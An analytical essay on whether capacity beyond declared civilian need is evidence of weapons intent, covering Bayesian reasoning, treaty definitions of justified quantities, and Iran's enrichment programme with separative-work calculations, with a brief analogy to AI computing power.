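# Capacity beyond declared civilian need as evidence of weapons intent

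## The argument from surplus capacity to hidden purpose

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow biological agents. Inspectors often cannot tell how the owner of such dual-use equipment intends to use it, so governments and analysts also consider how much of it a state has. When a state has much more capacity than its stated peaceful purpose requires, they often infer that the excess is for weapons. This reasoning has a long history in disputes over nuclear and biological programmes. It could also apply to artificial intelligence, if a state came to own far more computing power than its companies and citizens appear to need.

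Iran's uranium enrichment is the best-known recent case. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful, yet its plants produced a growing stock enriched to 60%. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) quote Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as saying that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to such levels. They add that uranium enriched above 20% has few legitimate peaceful applications. Both the grade and the amount of Iran's material were at odds with its stated purpose, which is a stronger sign of weapons intent than the amount alone.

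Two terms help in setting out the general argument. *Declared civilian need* is the amount of capacity that a state's stated peaceful purpose requires, by its own account or by an outside estimate. *Surplus capacity* is whatever remains after meeting that need. The argument then runs:

1. Outsiders can estimate the declared civilian need.
2. They can also measure the state's capacity, and it exceeds the need.
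3. Innocent causes seldom produce such a surplus.
4. A prohibited programme (here, one for making weapons) usually would produce one.

Conclusion: a prohibited programme is more probable than it seemed before anyone noticed the surplus.

Suppose a state has one power reactor and builds an enrichment plant that could fuel four. Premises 1 and 2 look like engineering questions. An analyst can calculate how much enrichment the reactor's fuel takes each year, and can estimate the plant's capacity by multiplying the number of centrifuges by the output of each. But the state may reply that it plans to build three more reactors, and the size of the surplus then depends on whether one believes the plan. Some treaties also tie permitted quantities to peaceful purposes, which gives the estimate legal weight.

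The other two premises are claims about how states behave, and both are open to doubt. Governments build ahead of demand, misjudge it, or want an impressive plant for its own sake. A government that does want weapons may keep its declared plant modest and do the forbidden work in a small secret one, leaving no surplus to find.

### How far a surplus moves the probability

The four premises can support a change in the probability of weapons intent, but they cannot prove it. The argument relies on the words "seldom" and "usually", so it leaves open the possibility of a peaceful state with a large surplus. A proof would require that innocent causes never produce a surplus, and governments sometimes overbuild civilian projects such as airports.

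Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. It takes two inputs. The *prior* is the probability that an observer gives to a prohibited programme before considering the surplus. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often a surplus appears when there is a prohibited programme than when there is none. In terms of odds, the rule is a multiplication:

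odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an observer starts with a prior of 10% that a programme is for weapons, or odds of 1 to 9. A surplus appears in 80% of weapons programmes and 20% of peaceful ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Seeing a surplus raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 states. Ten have weapons programmes, and eight of them have a surplus. The other 90 are peaceful, and 18 of them also have a surplus. Of the 26 states with a surplus, then, 8 are building weapons. Finding a surplus roughly triples the probability that a state has a weapons programme, from 10% to about 31%, but an observer who accused all 26 would still be wrong about 18 of them. Those 18 would be *false positives*, peaceful programmes wrongly judged to be weapons programmes.

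Most of the strength of the argument rests on premise 3, the claim that innocent causes seldom produce a surplus. If the share of peaceful programmes with a surplus fell from 20% to 5%, the ratio would rise from 4 to 16 and the probability from 31% to 64%. If half of peaceful programmes had a surplus, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability 15%. It is easier to show that a weapons programme would want a big plant, but this adds less to the argument. Even if every weapons programme had a surplus, instead of 80% of them, the ratio would rise only to 5 and the probability to 36%.

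A second sign with a ratio of 4 would multiply the odds again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. This works only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether a programme is peaceful, seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. An oversized enrichment plant and an oversized order for the uranium to feed it are nearly the same fact, so multiplying their ratios would count it twice.

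In real cases the prior has to be estimated, and one rough guide is the historical record. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012 and that 10 of them, a little under a third, went on to acquire arsenals. This figure is a poor fit. It counts countries with the capacity to make a bomb, whether or not they had more plant than they needed, and it groups countries that abandoned a weapons programme with those that never began one. It also describes countries that already had advanced technical capacity, so an observer who starts from a third and then adds the plant as fresh evidence risks counting some of the same capacity twice. The choice of prior matters a good deal, because the same surplus implies very different probabilities of weapons intent for a trusted state and a distrusted one.

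The nearest thing to the likelihood ratio in official practice is the IAEA's Physical Model, an encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of processes that make, use and dispose of reactor fuel. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) describes how analysts can use it to check whether the scale of what they observe is consistent with what a state has declared. IAEA staff and consultants also rate each indicator in the model, such as a machine or a material, as strong, medium or weak, depending on how specific it is to one step of the cycle. This rating corresponds to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, because a specific indicator seldom turns up for other reasons. Reed and Feldman propose a further rating for how necessary an item is to the step, which corresponds roughly to the numerator. For instance, engineers can make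 centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel or carbon fibre, so a state without maraging steel could still have a centrifuge programme.

These ratings help an analyst tell one fuel-cycle step from another, but they are less useful for determining purpose. A strong indicator of enrichment does not show whether the enriched uranium is for a reactor or a bomb, so the analyst has to rely on scale, grade and other evidence.

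### Decision, option and capability

People who argue from surplus capacity often use "weapons intent" in several senses without distinguishing them. It can mean that the state's leaders have decided to build weapons, or that they want to keep the option open. It can also mean only that the state could build weapons fairly quickly, though its leaders have not decided how to use that capability and may not even have thought about it.

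Levite and Dalton make similar distinctions for nuclear programmes. They use *latency* for capability that accumulates as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, with no plan to create a weapons option. *Hedging* is a strategy in which the state develops what it would need for a weapon but holds back for now. A *threshold state* has taken hedging furthest and could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. They compare the range from latency to threshold status to a mountain. On the lower path, a bystander cannot tell people out for a walk from people heading for the summit. Higher up, where the climb takes special skill and gear, a climber has made some choices but can still turn back.

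Hedging is common enough to affect this argument. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* lists it among the things that many states did instead of building the dozens of arsenals that forecasters had expected in the 1960s. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) returns to an earlier argument that countries can enjoy some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach reported preliminary evidence that countries able to build a bomb are less likely to become targets in military disputes. A government that believes this has a reason to pay for surplus capacity without going on to build a weapon.

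Suppose that ten of the hundred states have decided to build weapons, twenty are hedgers that want only the option, and seventy want neither. If hedgers overbuild as often as weapons builders do, four in five of each group have a surplus, which makes eight builders and sixteen hedgers. At the earlier rate of one in five, fourteen of the other seventy have one too. Of the 38 states with a surplus, eight (21%) have decided to build weapons and 24 (63%) want at least the option. Both percentages are about double those for all hundred states (10% and 30%). But there are still two hedgers for every builder, so on these assumptions a surplus does not help distinguish states that have decided to build weapons from those that want only the option.

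A surplus supports the three conclusions to very different degrees. It is close to direct evidence of capability because, whatever a state's leaders want today, spare plant shortens the time they would need for *breakout*, a rapid switch of declared civilian plant to making weapons material. It is moderate evidence that someone wanted at least the option. It is weak evidence of a decision, which analysts can better infer from signs that a hedger would be less likely to leave, such as the manufacture of weapon components. Enriched uranium is also only one part of what a state needs. Levite and Dalton list turning the material into a working explosive, delivery systems, and military plans for using them as well.

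American intelligence agencies accepted that Iran had the capability but not that it had decided to build a weapon. In testimony in 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Iran's enrichment was at its highest levels and unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In the same testimony, as Fox News reported, she said that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Some Iranian officials came close to saying openly that Iran had the option of building a weapon. Levite and Dalton quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who in 2024 compared a weapon to a car and said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each for its own purpose.

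The United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. According to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026), Gabbard reported no effort to rebuild them as of March 2026. In the invented example, finding no surplus would cut the probability of a weapons programme from 10% to under 3%. The lack of rebuilding in Iran is weaker evidence than that, because a government that expects more bombing has a reason not to rebuild, whatever its long-term aims.

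Keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons may also be lawful. Levite and Dalton observe that a threshold strategy assumes a state can reach the threshold without unequivocally breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Surplus capacity can therefore be decent evidence that a state wants an option the treaty does not clearly forbid.

### When quantity matters most

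Some equipment is recognizably military, so no argument from surplus capacity is needed to show its purpose. To identify where such an argument is needed, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sort technologies along two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how deeply a technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and in its civilian economy.

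Ballistic missiles in fixed silos are near the top of the scale for distinguishability, and biotechnology is near the bottom. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), drawing on Vaynman and Volpe, gives the example of a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Nuclear technology is at the low end for integration, since it generates electricity and arms a few specialised forces but most of the economy has no use for it. Semiconductors are at the high end because they are in nearly everything.

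Quantity matters most when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A battleship's heavy guns and armour show its purpose without any need to compare the shipyard's size with the demand for merchant ships, but a single centrifuge shows very little. Allied inspectors faced this problem in Germany after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture and many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery specially intended for war material. The appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's article cites the historian Richard Shuster on the difficulty of doing this. Many machines could do both jobs, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, was able to make artillery under the guise of railway work. An inspector can't tell what a lathe is for if it can turn either an axle or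 a gun barrel, but the number of lathes might be evidence. If the firm's railway orders required fifty lathes and it was running two hundred, inspectors would have reason to ask what the other 150 were for.

Comparing capacity with declared civilian need is less reliable when a technology is widely integrated into the economy and the military. Enriched uranium has few civilian customers, mostly reactors, which are easy to count. When a technology has thousands of kinds of customer, the declared civilian need is much vaguer and a state has more innocent reasons to own spare capacity. States are also reluctant to let inspectors measure that capacity, because the inspectors would have to enter places full of unrelated military and commercial secrets. The argument from surplus therefore works best for a technology like enrichment, where the equipment looks the same in civilian and military use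 but the civilian market is small. For biotechnology, the need for such an argument is just as great, but its first premise is much weaker.

The computing power that trains and runs AI models, or *compute*, shares that weakness. Vaynman and Volpe rate high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, in an appendix listing technologies they left out of their main study because those technologies are not weapons in themselves. Daley places advanced AI computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large physical installation that draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, which should help outsiders estimate how much compute a country has. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so outsiders who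 have counted the chips must still do most of the work of estimating civilian need.

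## How treaties define a justified quantity

Several arms control agreements refer to civilian need in some form, but most do not specify an amount, which makes the need harder for outsiders to estimate. Some limit only the dangerous material and not the facilities that could make it.

### Biological agents and chemicals

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, as reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forbids states to make or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protection against disease. The wording goes back to a British draft of 1969, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban is not absolute. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but a warehouse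 full of it would be hard to justify. The convention sets no numerical threshold between the two.

Article I also barely covers capacity. Its second clause bans equipment only if it is designed to use agents for hostile purposes, so it does not cover ordinary fermenters. Idle fermenters with ten times the capacity needed to supply a country's vaccine market would not in themselves break the article, though they might make other states suspicious.

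Negotiators later considered adding numerical limits. In 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which was drafting a verification protocol to the convention, considered a clause that would have let states store fixed "threshold" quantities of listed agents for defensive work. Some delegations objected that nobody can define a peaceful quantity without knowing the particular use, and that a state could use a defensive allowance to hide offensive work. They also pointed out that microbes multiply, so a stock below the threshold could exceed it within hours. Other delegations thought effective verification was impossible without thresholds.

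The point about multiplication is a strong argument against limits on stocks but a weaker one against limits on plant, because fermenters take longer to build than agents take to grow. Some of the draft's disputed wording would have required certain sites to declare themselves if they had 100 litres or more of production capacity. That threshold would have helped inspectors decide where to look, but it would not have defined how much capacity a country needed. The talks ended in 2001 with no protocol, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still listed measures on compliance and verification.

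The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. A state that held fifty times as much of a pesticide ingredient as it could use or sell would fail the condition on quantity, even if nobody could disprove its stated intentions.

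The convention also sets numerical limits for the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, which include nerve agents such as sarin. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and the state must be able to justify whatever it holds below that ceiling. A state must do most of its production at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres. A few other sites may make up to 10 kg a year each, and inspectors must check that the quantities at these sites are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". This check is close to the comparison that the argument from surplus capacity requires, and it is practical because the amounts are tiny and the legitimate uses few.

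Chemicals with bigger civilian markets have no such ceiling, and the convention relies on declarations instead. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a state reports each plant's production capacity, last year's output and trade, next year's expected output, and the purpose. If a plant exports directly, the state names the countries that buy. The convention defines production capacity as the yearly output a plant has shown in test runs set up for maximum quantity, or the design figure if there were no such runs. An inspector might learn from a declaration that a plant able to make 1,000 tonnes had made 100. The declaration rules do not set an acceptable ratio of output to capacity, although inspectors consider capacity and ease of conversion when deciding how often to visit. For the bulk industrial chemicals on Schedule 3, states report output only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and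 do not report plant capacity.

### Nuclear plants and ten-year plans

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no rule tying the size of a country's fuel-cycle plants to the needs of its reactors. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, on condition that they keep that promise. The treaty neither forbids nor expressly entitles a country with one reactor to build an enrichment plant that could fuel ten. *NPT Article IV* (Ford 2005), a statement of the American position to a conference reviewing the treaty, argues that the text does not address whether states have a right to the full fuel cycle.

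The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a supplementary agreement usually called the Additional Protocol, requires states that have accepted it to declare their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years and to update them every year. The IAEA can then compare a new plant with these plans. If a state says that its large enrichment plant is for future reactors, the reactors should appear in its declarations.

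The comparison is loose. The duty covers only plans approved by the appropriate authorities, so a government can talk about twenty reactors in speeches without declaring any. Under the protocol, the agency must also not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", although inspectors may ask about inconsistencies. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) describe the aim as assurance that the present programme is "generally consistent" with the plans. States should give intended results, locations and target dates, but are not asked for evidence of electricity demand or funding.

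The guidelines illustrate the format with an imaginary country, Ruritania. Its first declaration describes a planned power station with three reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each. By the next declaration, Ruritania has cut the plan to two reactors of 1,300 megawatts each, which reduces the planned capacity by 28%, from 3,600 to 2,600 megawatts. An enrichment plant sized for the original station would now be too large, even though nobody's intentions had changed.

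A reactor plan that a state declared years before it built an enrichment plant is better evidence of civilian need than one that appeared after other governments complained about the plant. States make no comparable declarations of their need for AI compute.

### "Practical needs" in the Iran negotiations

Negotiators with Iran did try to write a rule tying enrichment to need. The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), agreed by Iran and the E3+3 (Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia and China), set out an interim deal and the outline of a final one. The final deal was to allow an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", with agreed limits on its capacity, level of enrichment, locations and stocks. The text gave no figure for these needs and no method of calculating them, so they would be whatever the parties later agreed, and only for a fixed period. After that, Iran's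 programme was to have the same treatment as that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons, and the NPT has no rule tying enrichment to need.

The parties soon disagreed widely over how many centrifuges Iran should have. Hibbs (2014), in *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr*, reported that Iranian leaders put their need at the equivalent of about 240,000 first-generation centrifuges. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, said that more than a few thousand would make breakout unacceptably fast. The Iranian figure was a claim about fuel needs, while the American one was based on how long Iran would take to make material for a bomb. That time depends on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock, not on its number of reactors.

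Fuel needs alone could not easily have settled how much enrichment capacity Iran could justify. Iran had one power reactor, at Bushehr, and under a 1992 understanding Russia was to supply the reactor's fuel for as long as it ran. Hibbs argued that Iran also lacked the facilities, experience and intellectual property to turn enriched uranium into fuel for Bushehr, so more centrifuges would not make its supply any safer without Russian help. This is a good objection to Iran's figure for its needs during the deal. It is weaker over a longer period, because a government worried about depending on one foreign supplier has a reason to learn every step of making fuel, and may start with enrichment.

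Hibbs proposed a compromise that would initially allow Iran an enrichment capacity of about 10,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. An SWU is the standard measure of uranium enrichment work. Iran would enrich only for named reactors and send the product to a Russian company to make into fuel. The permitted capacity would then grow, and would grow more if Iran answered inspectors' questions and gave them wider access. The allowance would have depended partly on trust and partly on how much fuel the reactors used.

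The final agreement, the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *JCPOA* (2015), kept the words "consistent with practical needs" and added negotiated limits. One limit covered heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a state make plutonium. An annex quoted in Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016) estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required Iran to offer the excess for export. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) required Iran to send anything above 130 tonnes abroad before the deal took effect.

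On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured Iran's heavy water stock at 130.9 tonnes, less than 1% over the 130-tonne figure, and Iran shipped 20 tonnes out about a week later. The Financial Tribune reported that Iran maintained 130 tonnes was an estimate and so only a "soft" limit, which it could slightly exceed without a breach. The parties could therefore still argue about whether a written estimate of need was also a legal maximum.

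### Five meanings of need

A justified quantity is hard to define partly because "need" can mean at least five things: present consumption, planned growth, security of supply, export and an emergency reserve. Suppose a country has two power reactors that each use 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year. It makes the fuel for one and imports the fuel for the other. Its enrichment plant has a capacity of 600,000 SWU a year.

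| Meaning of need | What the country counts | Added need (SWU a year) | Surplus left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Present consumption | Fuel for the reactor it supplies itself | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Security of supply | Fuel for the other reactor, in case imports stop | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Planned growth | Two more reactors, due in eight years | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Export | Sales to a foreign power company | 100,000 | 100,000 |
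| Emergency reserve | Two years' fuel for the present reactors, built up over four years | 100,000 | 0 |

An analyst who counts only present consumption will conclude that the plant is six times as large as it should be. The government, counting all five, can say that the plant has no surplus capacity, even though both agree on what equipment it contains.

The government's total is too high because the five needs do not all arise at once. For the first four years the new reactors do not exist, so the country can use at most 400,000 SWU a year, which leaves a third of the plant spare. Once the reserve is full, the need falls to 300,000. It rises to 500,000 when the new reactors open, which is still below the plant's capacity unless the country starts another reserve for them. The total also includes some double counting, because two years' stored fuel already protects the country against a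 break in imports and so gives it less reason to keep standby capacity.

Some of these needs are much easier to check than others. Fuel records show present consumption, and signed contracts are good evidence of exports. A reserve has a limit, so a state that keeps enriching after filling it needs another explanation. Planned growth is harder to judge because reactors are often built late or not at all, but a site, a supplier and a construction loan make a plan more believable. Of the five needs, security of supply can justify the widest range of quantities. It depends on how likely the government thinks foreign suppliers are to cut it off, and a government that has been under sanctions can reasonably think this quite likely.

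The choice of definition also affects how strong the evidence is. Under the narrowest definition, many peaceful states will appear to have a surplus, so finding one is weak evidence of weapons intent. A surplus that remains after an analyst has allowed for all five needs is rarer and stronger evidence. But a broad definition makes it easier for a state to hide a weapons programme, because the state can describe the extra capacity as preparation for exports or for reactors it never intends to build.

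### A lawful surplus as evidence

A government with a large surplus may reply that it has broken no rule. The NPT does not require a state's fuel-cycle capacity to match its reactors' needs, and Article IV protects peaceful nuclear work. The government may add that this right is worth little if other states treat its use as a sign of guilt. Some governments went further, claiming that any state complying with the treaty has a specific right to the full fuel cycle and that attempts to restrict the technology are inconsistent with the treaty. Ford's statement was partly an answer to them.

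A lawful act can still be evidence of an unlawful purpose. A man may legally empty his bank account and buy a one-way ticket abroad, but a detective investigating missing money may still want to know why. Ford's list of signs that a state may be violating Article II includes some things that the treaty does not itself forbid, such as a programme with "little coherence for peaceful purposes but great coherence for weapons purposes". Ford was speaking for a government that wanted fewer countries to have enrichment plants, and "coherence" is as open to dispute as "need". Even so, whether a state is likely to be building a weapon is a question of fact, separate from what the treaty allows it to build.

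The right to overbuild weakens the evidence somewhat. If the law sets no limit on capacity, a larger number of peaceful states may end up with a surplus, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Ford said that more than 170 parties to the treaty had decided that enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) were costly and unnecessary. Owning an enrichment plant is therefore unusual, but his count does not measure how often peaceful owners build one that is too big, which is the figure needed here.

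The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals as chemical weapons when they are held in quantities inconsistent with permitted purposes, so proving the excess proves the breach. Under the NPT, by contrast, an analyst who has proved that an enrichment plant is larger than civilian need requires must still show what the plant is for.

How much proof is needed depends on what other states want to do with it. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask questions about an inconsistency, but it must let the state explain before drawing any conclusion. Suppliers have more freedom. Ford argued that the NPT does not oblige any country to sell a particular technology, and that suppliers should withhold help if they believe it would encourage proliferation. On that view, a government could refuse to export centrifuge parts even if its suspicions were much too weak to show that the buyer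 had broken the treaty.

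## Iran's enrichment plants measured against reactor fuel needs

Iran's enrichment capacity in 2014 was much too small to fuel a power reactor, although a common argument against Iran is that it built far more capacity than a civilian programme could need. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) put the capacity at about 24,000 SWU a year, counting every centrifuge installed at Natanz and Fordow in August 2014. Fuelling the reactor at Bushehr takes about 100,000 SWU a year by Hibbs's estimate, quoted in the same article, and 190,000 by Iran's. Iran could therefore have enriched at most about a quarter of the fuel for Bushehr, its only power reactor. Hibbs put the capacity of the centrifuges then in operation at only about 10,000 SWU a year.

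Russia had a contract to supply Bushehr's fuel, so the reactor needed nothing from Natanz or Fordow. Measured against present consumption, nearly all of the 24,000 SWU was surplus capacity, yet the plants were four to eight times too small for Iran to fuel Bushehr by itself. Both are cases of *scale mismatch*, meaning any poor fit between capacity and declared purpose. A plant with no customer makes people ask why it exists, while a plant too small for its stated purpose may be the first stage of a larger one.

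### The work in reactor fuel and in a bomb

A plant that cannot fuel one reactor can still make material for several bombs a year. The formula for separative work shows why. An enrichment plant divides its *feed* into a *product*, which has more uranium-235, and *tails*, which have less. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and xF, xP and xT the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears:

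F = P + T

F × xF = P × xP + T × xT

The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

Here V is the *value function*:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. A plant does more separative work as the difference in enrichment between its product and its tails grows.

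Take a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, about the size of Bushehr. It produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat. If it runs at full power for 330 days a year and gets 50 megawatt-days of heat from each kilogram of fuel, it uses about 20,000 kg of uranium a year. Bushehr's Russian fuel is 4.5% uranium-235, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Natural uranium is 0.711%, and 0.3% is a reasonable figure for the tails. Each kilogram of product then takes 10.219 kg of feed and leaves 9.219 kg of tails, and the work is:

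2.780 + (9.219 × 5.771) − (10.219 × 4.869) = 6.23 SWU

For 20,000 kg that comes to about 125,000 SWU. With 4% fuel it would be about 106,000, close to Hibbs's figure.

For a bomb, the IAEA's yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235, which means 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Each kilogram takes 218.248 kg of natural uranium and leaves 217.248 kg of tails:

1.758 + (217.248 × 5.771) − (218.248 × 4.869) = 193 SWU

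The total for 27.8 kg is about 5,400 SWU. A plant with more natural uranium to spare could leave 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails and need only about 4,700 SWU, so 5,000 is a reasonable round figure.

Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 31 times as much enrichment work as producing a kilogram of reactor fuel, but Bushehr needs about 720 times as many kilograms a year as one bomb does. A year's fuel for Bushehr therefore takes as much work as the uranium for 23 bombs. Iran's capacity of 24,000 separative work units (SWU) a year could have supplied a fifth of that fuel or, in principle, enough weapons-grade uranium for four bombs a year.

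A stock of reactor-grade uranium further shortens the time needed to enrich enough for a bomb, because most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 840 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, and only about 150 more to reach 90%. If a plant starts with 4.5% uranium and leaves 1% in the tails, a bomb's worth takes about 1,100 SWU, a fifth of the work needed from natural uranium.

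This arithmetic weakens the usual argument that surplus capacity shows weapons intent. Any plant large enough to fuel a single power reactor could also supply a nuclear arsenal, so an analyst cannot set a capacity limit that permits civilian fuel production but rules out weapons. An analyst can still ask why a plant stays for years at a size that suits a small arsenal better than a power station, but a peaceful enrichment industry also has to pass through that size as it grows.

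### Iran's case for 190,000 SWU

Iranian officials did not claim that their existing plants were sufficient. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Bushehr needed 190,000 SWU a year (ISNA, *Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel*, 2014). *Iran’s Practical Nuclear Needs*, a United States Institute of Peace summary of a report published on a quasi-official Iranian website, gives a more exact total of 190,738 SWU, before any allowance for waste.

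The 190,000 SWU that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly demanded is more than Bushehr needs. On the assumptions above, it would make about 30 tonnes of 4.5% fuel, and the reactor uses about 20. Lowering the tails assay to 0.2% would raise the need for 20 tonnes to about 154,000 SWU, which closes some of the gap. King's College London found the figure odd because it was too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for the five to twenty reactors that Iranian officials had talked about building. Khamenei may have expected negotiators to reduce it. The figure was also very small compared with other countries' enrichment programmes.

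Counting centrifuges instead of SWU can be misleading because machines differ in output. Salehi said in his interview that Iran's machines could each produce 24 SWU a year, so fewer than 8,000 would be enough for Bushehr. Iran's standard machine at the time produced about one SWU a year, and at that rate Bushehr would need 190,000 of them.

Iran wanted its own fuel supply mainly because foreign suppliers had failed to deliver before. According to the Iranian report, as summarised by USIP, Iran owned 10% of Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium, but did not receive its share of the output. In 2009 it could not get fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The report also argued that if Iran built 20 reactors, a cut in supply could cost it $4 billion a year.

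The history gives Iran a believable motive for building some enrichment capacity, but a plant that can replace only a fifth of a reactor's fuel offers little protection. The Iranian report also conceded that Iran was not making fuel rods for power plants, which supports Hibbs's objection that enrichment alone would not secure Bushehr's supply.

According to the Iranian report, Iran would not need the full capacity until 2021, when its contract with Russia ran out. The Associated Press reported that Bushehr was still running on Russian uranium as of November 2026. This counts against Iran's forecast, though not decisively, because Iran had accepted limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA) and so had good reason to keep buying from Russia even if it would have preferred not to.

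The planned reactors are a partly convincing explanation. Twenty of them would need about 2 million SWU a year at Hibbs's rate, far more than 190,000. Some of them appear in official declarations. The list of nuclear facilities in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) includes two more units at Bushehr and a power plant at Darkhovin. The IAEA has received no early design information for other reactors that Iran has publicly announced, because in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rule that requires it. A government that wanted future reactors to justify its enrichment would normally gain by documenting them. However, Iran dropped this rule along with its remaining commitments under the JCPOA, which the United States had left in 2018, so the refusal may have been a form of pressure rather than a sign that the planned reactors weren't real.

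Iran's third argument is that enrichment is its sovereign right. Iranian state media reported in Press TV's *Iran vows to protect its rights in response to ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* (2026) that the country's mission in Vienna had promised to protect its "inalienable rights". That right does not explain the amount of enrichment. A government would claim it whether it wanted only electricity or a bomb, so the claim barely changes the probability of either. Brazil also enriches uranium, and Japan enriches it and reprocesses used fuel, but neither arouses comparable suspicion.

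### The 20% and 60% stocks

The Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, runs on uranium enriched to just under 20%. Albright (2009), in *Annual Future Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Requirements for the Tehran Research Reactor*, calculated that it needs 9.2 to 18.4 kg of 19.75% enriched uranium a year. A reactor consumes about 1.25 grams of uranium-235 for each megawatt-day of heat, so the Tehran reactor would consume 0.91 to 1.82 kg a year if it ran at its rated 5 megawatts for 40% to 80% of the time. Operators remove the fuel when about half of its uranium-235 is gone, so they have to load twice as much uranium-235 as the reactor consumes.

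That takes about 350 to 700 SWU by the formula above. Iran's estimate of 830 SWU was still under 4% of its capacity in 2014.

Iran at first had a real need for 20% enriched uranium to fuel its research reactor. Argentina had sold it 116 kg in the late 1980s, and by 2009 that supply was running low. No other country would sell Iran more until October of that year, when negotiators proposed a swap. Albright calculated that if Iran sent Russia 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, it could get back about 120 kg enriched to 19.75%, enough to fuel the reactor for roughly 6 to 13 years. Iran ended up making its own. A peaceful government with a research reactor and no supplier might well have done the same, so the decision to enrich to 20% was weak evidence of weapons intent.

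The stock later exceeded the reactor's fuel needs, and Iran went on to enrich to 60%. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the agency's last estimates before it lost access. They cover uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The May figures here come from subtracting the changes the agency reported from those estimates.

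| Enriched up to | 17 May 2025 (kg) | 13 June 2025 (kg) | June stock compared with civilian use |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 2,221.4 | 2,391.1 | Below the grade of Bushehr's fuel |
| 5% | 5,508.8 | 6,024.4 | Less than a third of a year's fuel for Bushehr |
| 20% | 274.5 | 184.1 | 10 to 20 years' fuel for the Tehran reactor |
| 60% | 408.6 | 440.9 | Neither reactor uses it |

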